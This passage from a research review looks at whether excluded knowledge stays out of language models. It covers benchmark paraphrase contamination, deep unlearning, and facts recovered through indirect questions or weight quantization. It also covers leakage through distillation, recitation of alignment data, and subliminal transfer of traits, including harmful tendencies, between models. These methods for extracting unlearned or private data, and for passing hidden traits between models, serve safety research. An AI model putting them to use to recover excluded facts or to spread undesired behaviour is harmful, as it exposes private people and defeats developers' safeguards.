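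The comparison with similar texts suggests that being about the same subject isn't enough to raise a score. For MuSR, though, the highest cosine similarity in Olmo's data was only about 0.4, so the passages counted as similar were not much like murder mysteries.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow" because they mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. The evidence for this is the weakest part of the study. They paired MuSR with TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent when guessing would give about 24. That test was far too hard for the model to show whether it had become somewhat better at detective stories. They paired ZebraLogic with ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. HumanEval was a good match for MBPP, and there the semantic duplicates raised the score from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, so the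 model may have become better at programming in general.

The researchers also tried to use a realistic dose. For MBPP, about 40 percent of the passages in the closest 0.1 percent were duplicates, and 0.4 × 0.001 is 0.0004, or 4 duplicates of a given test item in every 10,000 training texts. They applied this rate to MuSR, putting four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, the scores on the unseen half were:

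| Model | Clean data | Data with semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion weights) | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The earlier web version gave larger gains of 13 to 19 points. The Olmo 3 result is less solid than the other two, because there was no difference after five passes and the later gap came partly from the model trained on clean data getting worse.

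"Realistic" also needs some qualification. The duplication rate comes from simple Python exercises, which people write often. For CodeForces, the researchers confirmed only 1,150 duplicate pairs for 468 problems, and for MuSR they found no natural duplicates. Each MuSR mystery had a realistic number of duplicates, but together the duplicates made up 5 percent of the fine-tuning set, which is a large share for murder mysteries.

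Timing probably matters as well. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that, in models of up to 1.6 billion weights, even 144 repetitions of a test question stopped having an effect when training used more than five times the amount of data usually considered most efficient for a model's size. Many modern developers train on that much data, so duplicates that a large model reads early in pretraining may do little. Duplicates in the final stages are more worrying, because the model has less time to forget them.

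### Where a paraphrase ends

Some duplicates resemble ordinary teaching material. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge matched it to a training text on finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The same method solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. The method is standard textbook material, and a student who saw that it applied to the exercise would have solved it legitimately.

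Researchers differ on whether to remove training problems that repeat a test question with changed numbers. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, counts a reworded test problem as contamination, but not one with new numbers and a different answer. By that rule, the baker question with 60 rolls can stay. Nvidia, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also allows removing training problems that differ from a test question only in their numbers or surface details, if a judge model rates the unfair advantage as serious enough. It keeps texts that share only a topic or format. Yang and colleagues left the question of changed numbers open.

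The line between legitimate knowledge and a semantic duplicate is also hard to draw for facts, because it depends on why the developer is excluding text. Yang and colleagues' method flagged a passage explaining that a Reuben sandwich contains corned beef, because MMLU includes a question about which meat is in one. But a general knowledge quiz is supposed to test what a model has learned from reading, and if developers removed every text that gave an answer, no model could pass. If the developer instead wants the model not to know what is in a Reuben sandwich, every such passage has to be removed, even if its writer never saw the quiz.

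### What a filter on meaning would cost

Xin measured how much useful data different filters throw away. The study covered six benchmarks and 16 public collections of mathematics problems containing 1.67 million items. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing the filters' results. The table gives the accuracy on collections and test questions that Xin had set aside for a final check. The filters with a cosine threshold also remove anything that matches in wording.

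| Filter | Items removed | Flagged pairs that were real duplicates | Known duplicates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82 | 100% | 7% |
| Shared wording | 1,021 | 70% | 30% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 1,491 | 82% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 67% | 88% |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% |
| Combined filter with a model judge | 1,314 | 98% | 98% |

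Of the 59 individual items Xin examined that the 0.80 threshold would remove, 52 were distinct problems that should have stayed. Xin's reviewers did not count problems with changed numbers as duplicates, so some of these removals would be correct under a looser definition. No cosine threshold was both accurate and thorough, but adding a model judge nearly solved the problem, at least for duplicates that the first search found.

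Even the crudest filter removed less than 1 percent of the data, but the texts lost are the ones most like those it was meant to exclude. A developer may need exactly these texts to teach related skills.

The computing required is greater but not prohibitive for a large company. If processing 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data took two days on eight chips, processing all of it would take about 200 days on the same chips, or two days on 800. Running the judge would require additional computing.

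Nvidia already uses a filter of this kind on its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. It selects candidates by shared n-grams and embeddings, then has Claude Opus 4.6 judge them. About a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, had matches in the data, including some translated into Chinese. To test the filter, the developers altered questions from two benchmarks. The filter found 97 and 93 percent of the paraphrases and 95 and 79 percent of the translations, but only 74 and 65 percent of the problems that a model had restated in more general terms.

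A developer can therefore now remove most ordinary paraphrases of a known text. The filter is weaker on more abstract versions, which are closer to the kind of duplicate that was most common in Olmo 3's data. Like simpler text matching, it must also be given the texts to exclude, but a developer who wants to exclude a dangerous skill usually has only examples of it.

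## Working out an excluded fact from what remains

A filter that compares meaning looks for texts that state an excluded fact, so it will probably keep texts that imply the fact only in combination. Suppose one page names Xavier Ross as Camila Flores's husband, and another names him as Wyatt Ross's father. Neither page identifies Camila's children, but a reader of both would conclude that Wyatt is probably her son.

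A model can work out a missing fact by deduction from a few retained facts, or by induction from many hints that are each too weak to settle anything. It may do either without showing any steps. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for drawing a conclusion from facts that were in the training data but are not in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name, without thinking first, the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The answer, Camilo José Cela, depends on the year 1989, which appears nowhere in the exchange. Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that has written "1989" then only has to recall who won the prize that year.

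### Deep unlearning

Camila's family comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They define deep unlearning as removal after which the target fact no longer follows from what the model retains. Let K be the facts in the model, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child". Let Ω(K \ U, R) be everything that follows from the remaining facts when someone applies the rules as often as possible. A method has deeply unlearned the target k if and only if

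k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

Suppose the target is that Wyatt is Camila's child, and that Wyatt has a sister, Nora, with the same parents. The model also holds the six facts in the table below. Deleting "Wyatt's mother is Camila" is the obvious first step, but Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father together still give the answer. So do Wyatt's sister and her mother. At least three of the six facts have to go, and only two choices of three work:

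| Fact in the model | Option 1: detach Wyatt | Option 2: detach Camila |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | Remove | Remove |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Remove | Keep |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora | Remove | Keep |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | Keep | Remove |
| Nora's mother is Camila | Keep | Remove |
| Nora's father is Xavier | Keep | Keep |

Other choices fail because the model can infer the deleted facts from those that remain. If the developer deletes the fact about Wyatt's father but keeps the fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister, the model can infer his father from Nora's, and then his mother from Camila's marriage. The two options that work both remove a lot of other information. One leaves Wyatt with no recorded family, and the other removes Camila's marriage and both her children from the record.

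The rules also don't always hold, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. But a probable answer about a private person can do nearly as much harm as a certain one.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four small models on the facts and then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Making a single relationship impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten others. The researchers measured how much of the smallest set of facts that had to be removed each method did remove, and how many of the other facts survived. None of the four methods reached 80 percent on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the facts to be forgotten. When it removed 80 percent of the necessary facts from Llama 2, it also removed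 23 percent of the others. Even that was not deep unlearning, because the target can be recovered if any one chain of deduction remains.

### Choosing which facts to cut

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce the damage. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target. It then picks the set of facts to remove that breaks every chain it found and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. This is a standard problem in graph theory called a minimum cut.

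The researchers tested it on 100 relationships between Harry Potter characters. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley can be deduced to be siblings because they have the same parents. A deduction needs every fact in its chain, so the researchers scored how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact fell. If the model answered wrongly about any fact in the chain, they counted the chain as completely broken. The table shows the results for one unlearning method, negative preference optimization, which makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model.

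| Model | Facts removed | Weakening of supporting chains | Nearby answers unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| | Targets only | 79.4% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts found | 96.5% | 64.7% | 87.8% |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 92.6% | 77.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 0% | 100% | 81.4% |
| | Targets only | 56.8% | 89.7% | 74.6% |
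| | Targets and all supporting facts found | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 70.0% | 90.0% | 71.2% |

Removing every supporting fact from Gemma badly damaged the model. Removing only the minimum cut kept it usable but left many chains largely intact. Removing only the targets also weakened the chains a lot, even though the chains exclude the target. Unlearning probably damaged neighbouring facts by accident, and some of the 100 targets may have been links in other targets' chains.

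The method can break only the chains it finds. On Gemma, its search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference graph that the researchers built from the books contained 2,794. The method also worked less well as the list of targets grew. Across five unlearning methods on Qwen, the average weakening fell from 99 percent with 50 targets to 73 percent with 200. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject would have far more than 200 targets.

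### Indirect questions about a hidden fact

Sometimes an indirect question works because the unlearned fact is still in the model's weights. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, unlearned single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then tested questions that depend on them, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. If the model had lost the first fact, it could not use it to work out the birthplace. But with one method, the right answers to 90.0 percent of these questions were still extractable from Llama 3.1, compared with 98.1 percent before unlearning. The removal was weak even against direct questions, which could still extract 66.8 percent of the unlearned facts, but the indirect questions had a much higher success rate.

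*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six kinds of indirect question, six unlearning methods and three models. For example, a question might ask on which continent a man called Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B lost after unlearning with four of the methods. A low number means the model could still answer.

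| Route to the unlearned fact | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0% | 71.9% | 59.0% | 22.0% |
| Chain of two facts | 82.8% | 60.6% | 63.5% | 33.0% |
| General rule applied to a case | 76.7% | 63.0% | 52.7% | 6.8% |
| Another name for the same thing | 69.1% | 59.9% | 39.8% | 81.6% |
| What several things have in common | 74.7% | 44.3% | 69.4% | 87.9% |
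| Elimination of the alternatives | 33.3% | 31.4% | 34.9% | 81.3% |
| Backwards from a false consequence | 88.6% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 10.6% |

(The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted facts and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.)

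The kind of question that was hardest to block varied by method, so an evaluator who tries only direct questions and simple chains can badly overestimate what a method has removed. The scores also reflect guessing as well as leakage, since a continent is easier to guess than a country, and a model may place Louis Joseph in Europe from his name alone.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers that the unlearned models had stopped giving, without further training. They rounded the weights to lower precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. For Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, this restored 85.7 percent of the direct answers and 88.5 percent of the indirect ones. Unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding erases the changes.

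### Combining facts without writing them down

Early studies suggested that models were poor at combining facts from training. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, trained Llama 2 on the birth years of some invented people and on who was born in the same year as whom. They then asked for birth years that followed from these facts. The model was right 5 percent of the time, the same as guessing among 20 possible years. When the facts were in the prompt, it was right every time.

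*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar failure with pairs of invented facts in stronger models, including GPT-4o. But the models could succeed when one fact in the pair was real. This matters for exclusion because most of what a filtered model retains is real knowledge from pretraining.

Newer models are much better at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of these two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. On three-step questions they got 3.9 and 34 percent, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. Users cannot switch off reasoning in Gemini's interface, so Greenblatt used a workaround and sees a small chance that hidden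 reasoning inflated Gemini's scores.

These limits apply only to immediate answers. A model that can recall each fact separately can write them down one by one, so that it has them all in its context, as Hu and colleagues' model did when the facts were in its prompt. But when Hu and colleagues trained their model to write out the steps, it got better at comparing two people's birth years but still could not recall which people shared a birth year.

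### Induction from many weak hints

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of induction, tested whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across many training documents. The researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) random labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of the distance or direction from each labelled city to known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so none was close enough to reveal the answer. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

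No single statement identifies a city. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle. A distance from a second city usually leaves two possible areas, a third rules one out, and hundreds more average out the errors. The training data included no questions about what the labelled cities were.

When the researchers asked for the name of the city behind a label, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Their baseline was how often the model gave the same name for a randomly chosen label, which controls for a model that tends to answer "Paris" whatever the label. Guessing among the five cities would score 20 percent. The fine-tuned model could also use what it had inferred. Given five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, it assigned 57 percent of its probability to the dish from the right country.

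The model seems to have worked out the cities during training rather than when it answered. The original GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when it had up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and could not write out its reasoning.

In other experiments, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could write down the functions themselves, such as x + 14 and even x + 883. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. But the two models differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence that induction improves with scale.

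Performance dropped quickly as the hidden pattern became more complex. GPT-3.5 performed poorly on functions that combined multiplication and addition. When each training example came from one of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair more often than chance, but its accuracy was still low. Strong expectations also caused errors. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. They therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment. So hints may be least effective when the excluded fact is surprising.

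Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to work out excluded facts where it mattered for safety. Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it examples of one chatbot's behaviour and asked the model for its own name. It could identify Pangolin, which always replies in German, but not Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, or Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels.

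Models seem to pick up broad themes more readily. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it act more generally as if it lived in that century. Another model, trained on insecure code, could describe its own code as insecure. But acting out a familiar period or describing a habit is easier than finding a specific technical fact. None of these experiments tested whether a model can recover a dangerous fact from hints scattered through ordinary pretraining data, where relevant documents are rare and nobody has chosen them to imply one answer.

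### Must filtering fail against a strong reasoner?

If reasoning can fill gaps, a sufficiently capable model might seem able to work out anything that a developer filters. But reasoning can only use evidence that exists. Suppose a fact has a number of possible answers, and each hint is L times as likely to appear if a given answer is right than if it is wrong. If the hints are independent, then

odds after n hints = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × ... × Lₙ.

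Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers, and each independent hint is 1.1 times as likely to appear if the right answer is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio, L, of 1.1). A perfect reasoner then needs 73 hints to reach even odds on the right answer. If L = 1 for every remaining text, even a million texts don't change the odds, and a more intelligent model does no better than a weak one.

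A model can work out some excluded facts from general knowledge. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has published the proof. Much of physics and chemistry is similar. Hassabis's proposed general relativity test makes sense because Einstein reached the theory without much new data. Filtering can delay a strong reasoner, but to stop it the developer would also have to remove the underlying principles, which are usually what makes the model useful. The damage to Gemma shows on a small scale what can happen when a developer removes everything that supports a set of facts.

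A password, a home address and the founding year in Deeb and Roger's example are arbitrary facts, which no principle determines. But an arbitrary fact can still be inferred from texts that depend on it. The researchers picked the label City 50337 for Paris at random, yet the distances revealed which city it was. Filtering can keep an arbitrary fact from even a perfect reasoner, but only if it removes the texts that depend on the fact as well as those that state it.

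Some excluded facts can't be worked out without an experiment. General knowledge may suggest twenty plausible ways to make a chemical process work without showing which one does. A strong reasoner can shorten the list, and published results on similar processes may shorten it further. If several candidates remain, someone has to test them. Filtering the fact out of the training data then makes it slower and more expensive to get, which may be enough to stop an amateur but not a well-equipped laboratory.

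Long chains of reasoning are also unreliable when nobody can check the steps. A model that works out each of ten independent steps correctly 90 percent of the time will get the whole procedure right only about 35 percent of the time. In mathematics or programming, a model can often test its work and correct mistakes, but in biology it usually needs a laboratory to do that.

The argument that filtering must fail therefore holds for theorems, which a model can derive from what remains, but not for passwords. Dangerous skills are harder to classify because they mix textbook principles with details that people found by trial and error. A developer who can't filter everything would probably gain most by removing those details, along with the reports that reveal them indirectly, because a model can't recover them through better reasoning alone.

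## Learning excluded knowledge from another model

Even if no remaining web page reveals a home address, another company's model may still store it. A developer who trains a new model on that model's outputs can bring the address back without ever handling the page it came from. In this kind of training, called distillation, the existing model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Distillation is popular because it inexpensively gives a small model much of a large one's ability.

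The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities or from text the teacher generated. Probabilities carry far more information per example, but a developer usually needs the teacher's weights to get all of them. Text is available to anyone who can use the teacher. It also ends up on the web, where another developer's crawler may collect it even if that developer never decided to distil a model.

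### Soft labels and temperature

Suppose a teacher sorts inputs into three classes. For each input it computes a score for each class, called a logit, and for one input the logits are 5, 3 and 0. A plain label keeps only the winner, class 1. A soft label keeps the whole set of probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits:

p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and τ is the temperature, which sets how evenly the function spreads the probability.

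| Temperature | Class 1 (logit 5) | Class 2 (logit 3) | Class 3 (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 34.1% | 33.4% | 32.4% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the soft label is practically a plain label. At 100, the classes have almost equal probabilities. At temperatures in between, the student also learns that the teacher gave class 2 a much higher probability than class 3. No finite temperature destroys this information in exact arithmetic, because τ × ln(p₁/p₂) always equals z₁ − z₂, which is 2 in this example. But training is not exact, and at a temperature of 0.1 class 2 has a probability of about two in a billion, which has almost no effect on the student.

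A language model does the same, with tokens as its classes. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tokens that never appear in the text.

### Recovering data the student never saw

A soft label can leak information about inputs other than its own, which makes soft labels a greater concern for exclusion. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) found this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They scattered points on a plane and gave each point one of three labels at random, so a network could only memorize them. Once a teacher had memorized every point, they trained students on 60 percent of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on plain labels scored about 30 percent, which is roughly chance, while students trained on soft labels scored about 50 percent.

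This is possible because one set of weights produces all the teacher's answers. Every output is a clue about the weights, and the weights contain the other answers too. The simplest case is logistic regression with two classes. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the teacher multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w_d x_d.

A linear teacher model classifies each input by the sign of z, a weighted sum of the input's d features. If a student model receives z itself, each example gives it one linear equation in the d unknown weights. With d independent equations, it can solve for all the weights and match the teacher on every input, including the items that the developer held back. A label gives only the sign of z, which narrows the range of possible weights.

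Let n be the number of items the teacher memorized and ρ the fraction that the student sees. The student can solve for the weights once ρn is at least d, or in other words once n/d ≥ 1/ρ. But a linear teacher can memorize random labels only while n/d is at most about 2. Complete recovery therefore requires

1/ρ ≤ n/d ≤ 2,

so the student has to see at least half of the data. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with 1,600 weights and a student that saw 80 percent of the items. The theory puts the threshold at n/d = 1.25. In the experiment the student reached 99 percent accuracy on the missing fifth at about 1.26, when the teacher had memorized roughly 2,000 items. With somewhat less data the student still beat chance. In networks with a hidden layer the change could be abrupt, with students that were only partly right jumping to 100 percent in the middle of training.

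The researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks often memorize such sums long before they discover the rule, so the researchers could stop training a teacher while it was still mostly memorizing. It had trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. At a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of the teacher's sums got all its other memorized sums right, but did as badly as the teacher on sums that neither had seen. They had evidently copied what the teacher had memorized without finding the rule. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference. The students worked out the rule themselves if they had enough data, and failed otherwise.

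The experiment closest to a test on language used GPT-2. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes, and the students trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences.

| Share of the teacher's sequences that the student saw | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

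These pairs resemble arbitrary facts, such as which phone number belongs to whom, so the result is a warning. But the conditions favoured leakage, because the teacher and student had the same architecture and the student trained on the same kind of item that it later had to recover. A developer who wants to exclude virology would not normally train the student on half of the teacher's virology material. Real models also learn facts and general patterns together. Behrens and Zdeborová did not study that mixture, and even with GPT-2 they never saw complete recovery. The experiments show that memorized data can leak through soft labels, but not how much would leak when a company distils a large model on ordinary text.

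In one smaller test, the student's training set contained no inputs from one class, but the soft labels for the other inputs included that class's probability. The student could still recognize some members of the missing class. It performed worse when those probabilities were also set to zero. A developer who distils with soft labels should therefore filter the probabilities as well as the text.

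### A teacher that grades the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own training text. The teacher model computes probabilities for each next token in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use this method after pretraining.

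On-policy distillation makes knowledge harder to exclude because the student writes all the text, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. Suppose the student writes "The reaction works best at a temperature of" and then a wrong number. A text filter finds nothing to remove, but the teacher gives the right number a higher probability at that point, and the student learns from it.

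Some developers give the teacher extra material that the student never sees, such as a reference answer. In a hospital, this might be a doctor's confidential case notes. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trained student reveals which records the teacher had. They used membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, on 15 students trained this way in mathematics, medical question answering or programming. Their test averaged 0.875 at telling used records from unused ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing test for each student averaged 0.614, or 0.826 when the existing tests also examined text the student had generated.

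An attacker must already have the record, the teacher, and the model from which the student started. The test therefore reveals that a hospital used a particular case, but not what the notes say. Material that the developer kept out of the student's input still left a measurable trace in the student's weights. Lu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which students leaked membership information about the teacher's own training data.

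### Text that other models wrote

Distillation between companies mostly relies on text, because commercial services return text and at most a few of the probabilities behind it. According to the newsletter Turing Post, a White House memo in April 2026 treated foreign companies' distillation of American models as a form of theft. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers that month, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons for the developers' progress, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). Whether or not it is theft, the practice is evidently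 common, and a developer who distils a rival's model is unlikely to learn from the rival what it filtered out.

Developers produce much of this text openly and for ordinary reasons. They may use a teacher to generate whole synthetic corpora, such as textbook chapters or sets of exercises, or to rewrite web pages more clearly. They may also collect the teacher's answers to thousands of instructions and fine-tune the student on them. In each case the teacher can add facts from its own training data. If nobody filtered those data, the facts may include some that the student's developer deliberately excluded.

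Rewriting is the least obvious of these risks, because the developer may already have filtered the original pages. Suppose a page describes a chemical process, and a filter removes the one sentence that gives a crucial quantity. A teacher model that knows the process might fill in the quantity when it rewrites the page, so that the new version contains the excluded fact.

The usual signals can't catch excluded knowledge in a teacher model's text. A teacher that learned from a newspaper article doesn't reproduce the newspaper's robots.txt file, and one that learned from a benchmark can discuss its questions without repeating the canary string. A new text about an old subject has no catalogue date to show that it is new. The remaining option is to filter the teacher's text by its content, which paraphrases make difficult. Without such filtering, excluded material can get through, as reworded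 HumanEval tasks did in CodeAlpaca.

It is also hard to find out what a teacher model was trained on. Olmo 3's training data are public, but its instruction data contain answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The developers of those two models have not published their training data, so outsiders can read the answers used to train Olmo 3 but can't check what data the teachers were trained on.

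Knowledge becomes harder to trace as it passes through more models. If model A writes training text for model B, and B writes some for C, C's records may list only B. Some knowledge is also lost at each step. If each student picked up 80 percent of the facts its teacher could recall, about half would be left after three generations (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but those facts would have no link to their original source. When people post a model's answers on the web without saying so, the record no longer shows even which model wrote them, unless the model's developer hid a fingerprint in its outputs.

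### Reciting the training data

Sometimes a teacher model passes on its training examples almost unchanged. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Olmo 2, an earlier open model from the same institute. They prompted it with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model made up a user's question and then answered it. The researchers generated a million such texts and searched the 939,000 examples from one of the model's fine-tuning stages for the closest match to each.

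Many were near copies of training examples. One was a multiple-choice algebra problem with the same question, correct option and garbled explanation as a training example, but different wrong options. An embedding model gave the pair a similarity of 0.99, while a standard measure of matching characters gave it 0.70, well below the 0.9 often used as the threshold for memorization. The researchers conservatively estimate that character matching undercounts such copies at least tenfold.

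Barbero and colleagues conclude that anyone who distils a model is partly training on the data its developer used. They had a model generate its own questions, trained another model on the text they extracted, and found that it recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. Ordinary distillation probably produces less recitation, since developers normally give the teacher specific questions. A high embedding similarity score can also mean only that two problems are of the same type. However, a near copy is enough to bring back excluded knowledge, whether or not it counts as memorized.

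Filtering a teacher model's text may fail even when the filter finds every relevant passage. Google DeepMind investigated why its Gemini models' responses often question whether the year is 2026. The researchers took Gemini 3 Flash before its usual fine-tuning and trained it on answers to 10,000 questions from Olmo 3's instruction data. The behavior appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers but largely went away when the answers came from other developers' models.

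For 734 of the questions, one of the answers mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to these questions with the ones in Olmo's data, the student no longer showed the habit. Deleting the questions instead had almost no effect, so Gemini's answers to the other questions must have been enough to pass the habit on. The habit is a behaviour rather than excluded knowledge, but it concerns a fact, the current year. The result suggests that a developer may sometimes have to replace bad examples with good ones, not just remove them.

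### Subliminal learning

A student model can also learn things from text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning, and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree and then had it generate only numbers. They trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on those numbers and asked about its preferences. This student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

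The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed this tendency on through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with unpleasant associations. The subject matter seems to affect only the strength of the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports that random numbers and gibberish carried a preference better than answers to medical questions did, but the medical answers still gave a rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 3.2 percent without a biased teacher.

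The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the student starts with weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

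Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the two models is no longer Δ, and the argument fails. It also says nothing about which parts of Δ the student picks up first, or how fast.

### Disputes over the explanation

Researchers still disagree about how a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes one early idea, that some tokens become entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A prompt containing "087" can then make a model favour owls. But other researchers later trained student models only on tokens that were not entangled, and the students still acquired the preference.

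*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account. The teacher gets its preference from a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The prompt "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in much the same direction whatever the teacher is writing. Researchers can imitate this shift in a model without the prompt by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activity. A student trained on numbers the teacher writes develops a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activity along that direction to its original level, more than half of the preference disappeared.

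Their account also helps explain why a preference sometimes fails to transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried on one model, including raccoons and giraffes, the vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not acquire the preference either. A vector's side effects on numbers also differ from model to model, so training one model on another's numbers would do little to pass on a preference.

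Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. They found the expected vector in students only when they had biased the teacher with a vector. Students whose teachers had a system prompt instead learned the preference about as well or better, but without a matching vector. The two research groups mostly used different models and defined the vector differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections in the network rather than on meaning.

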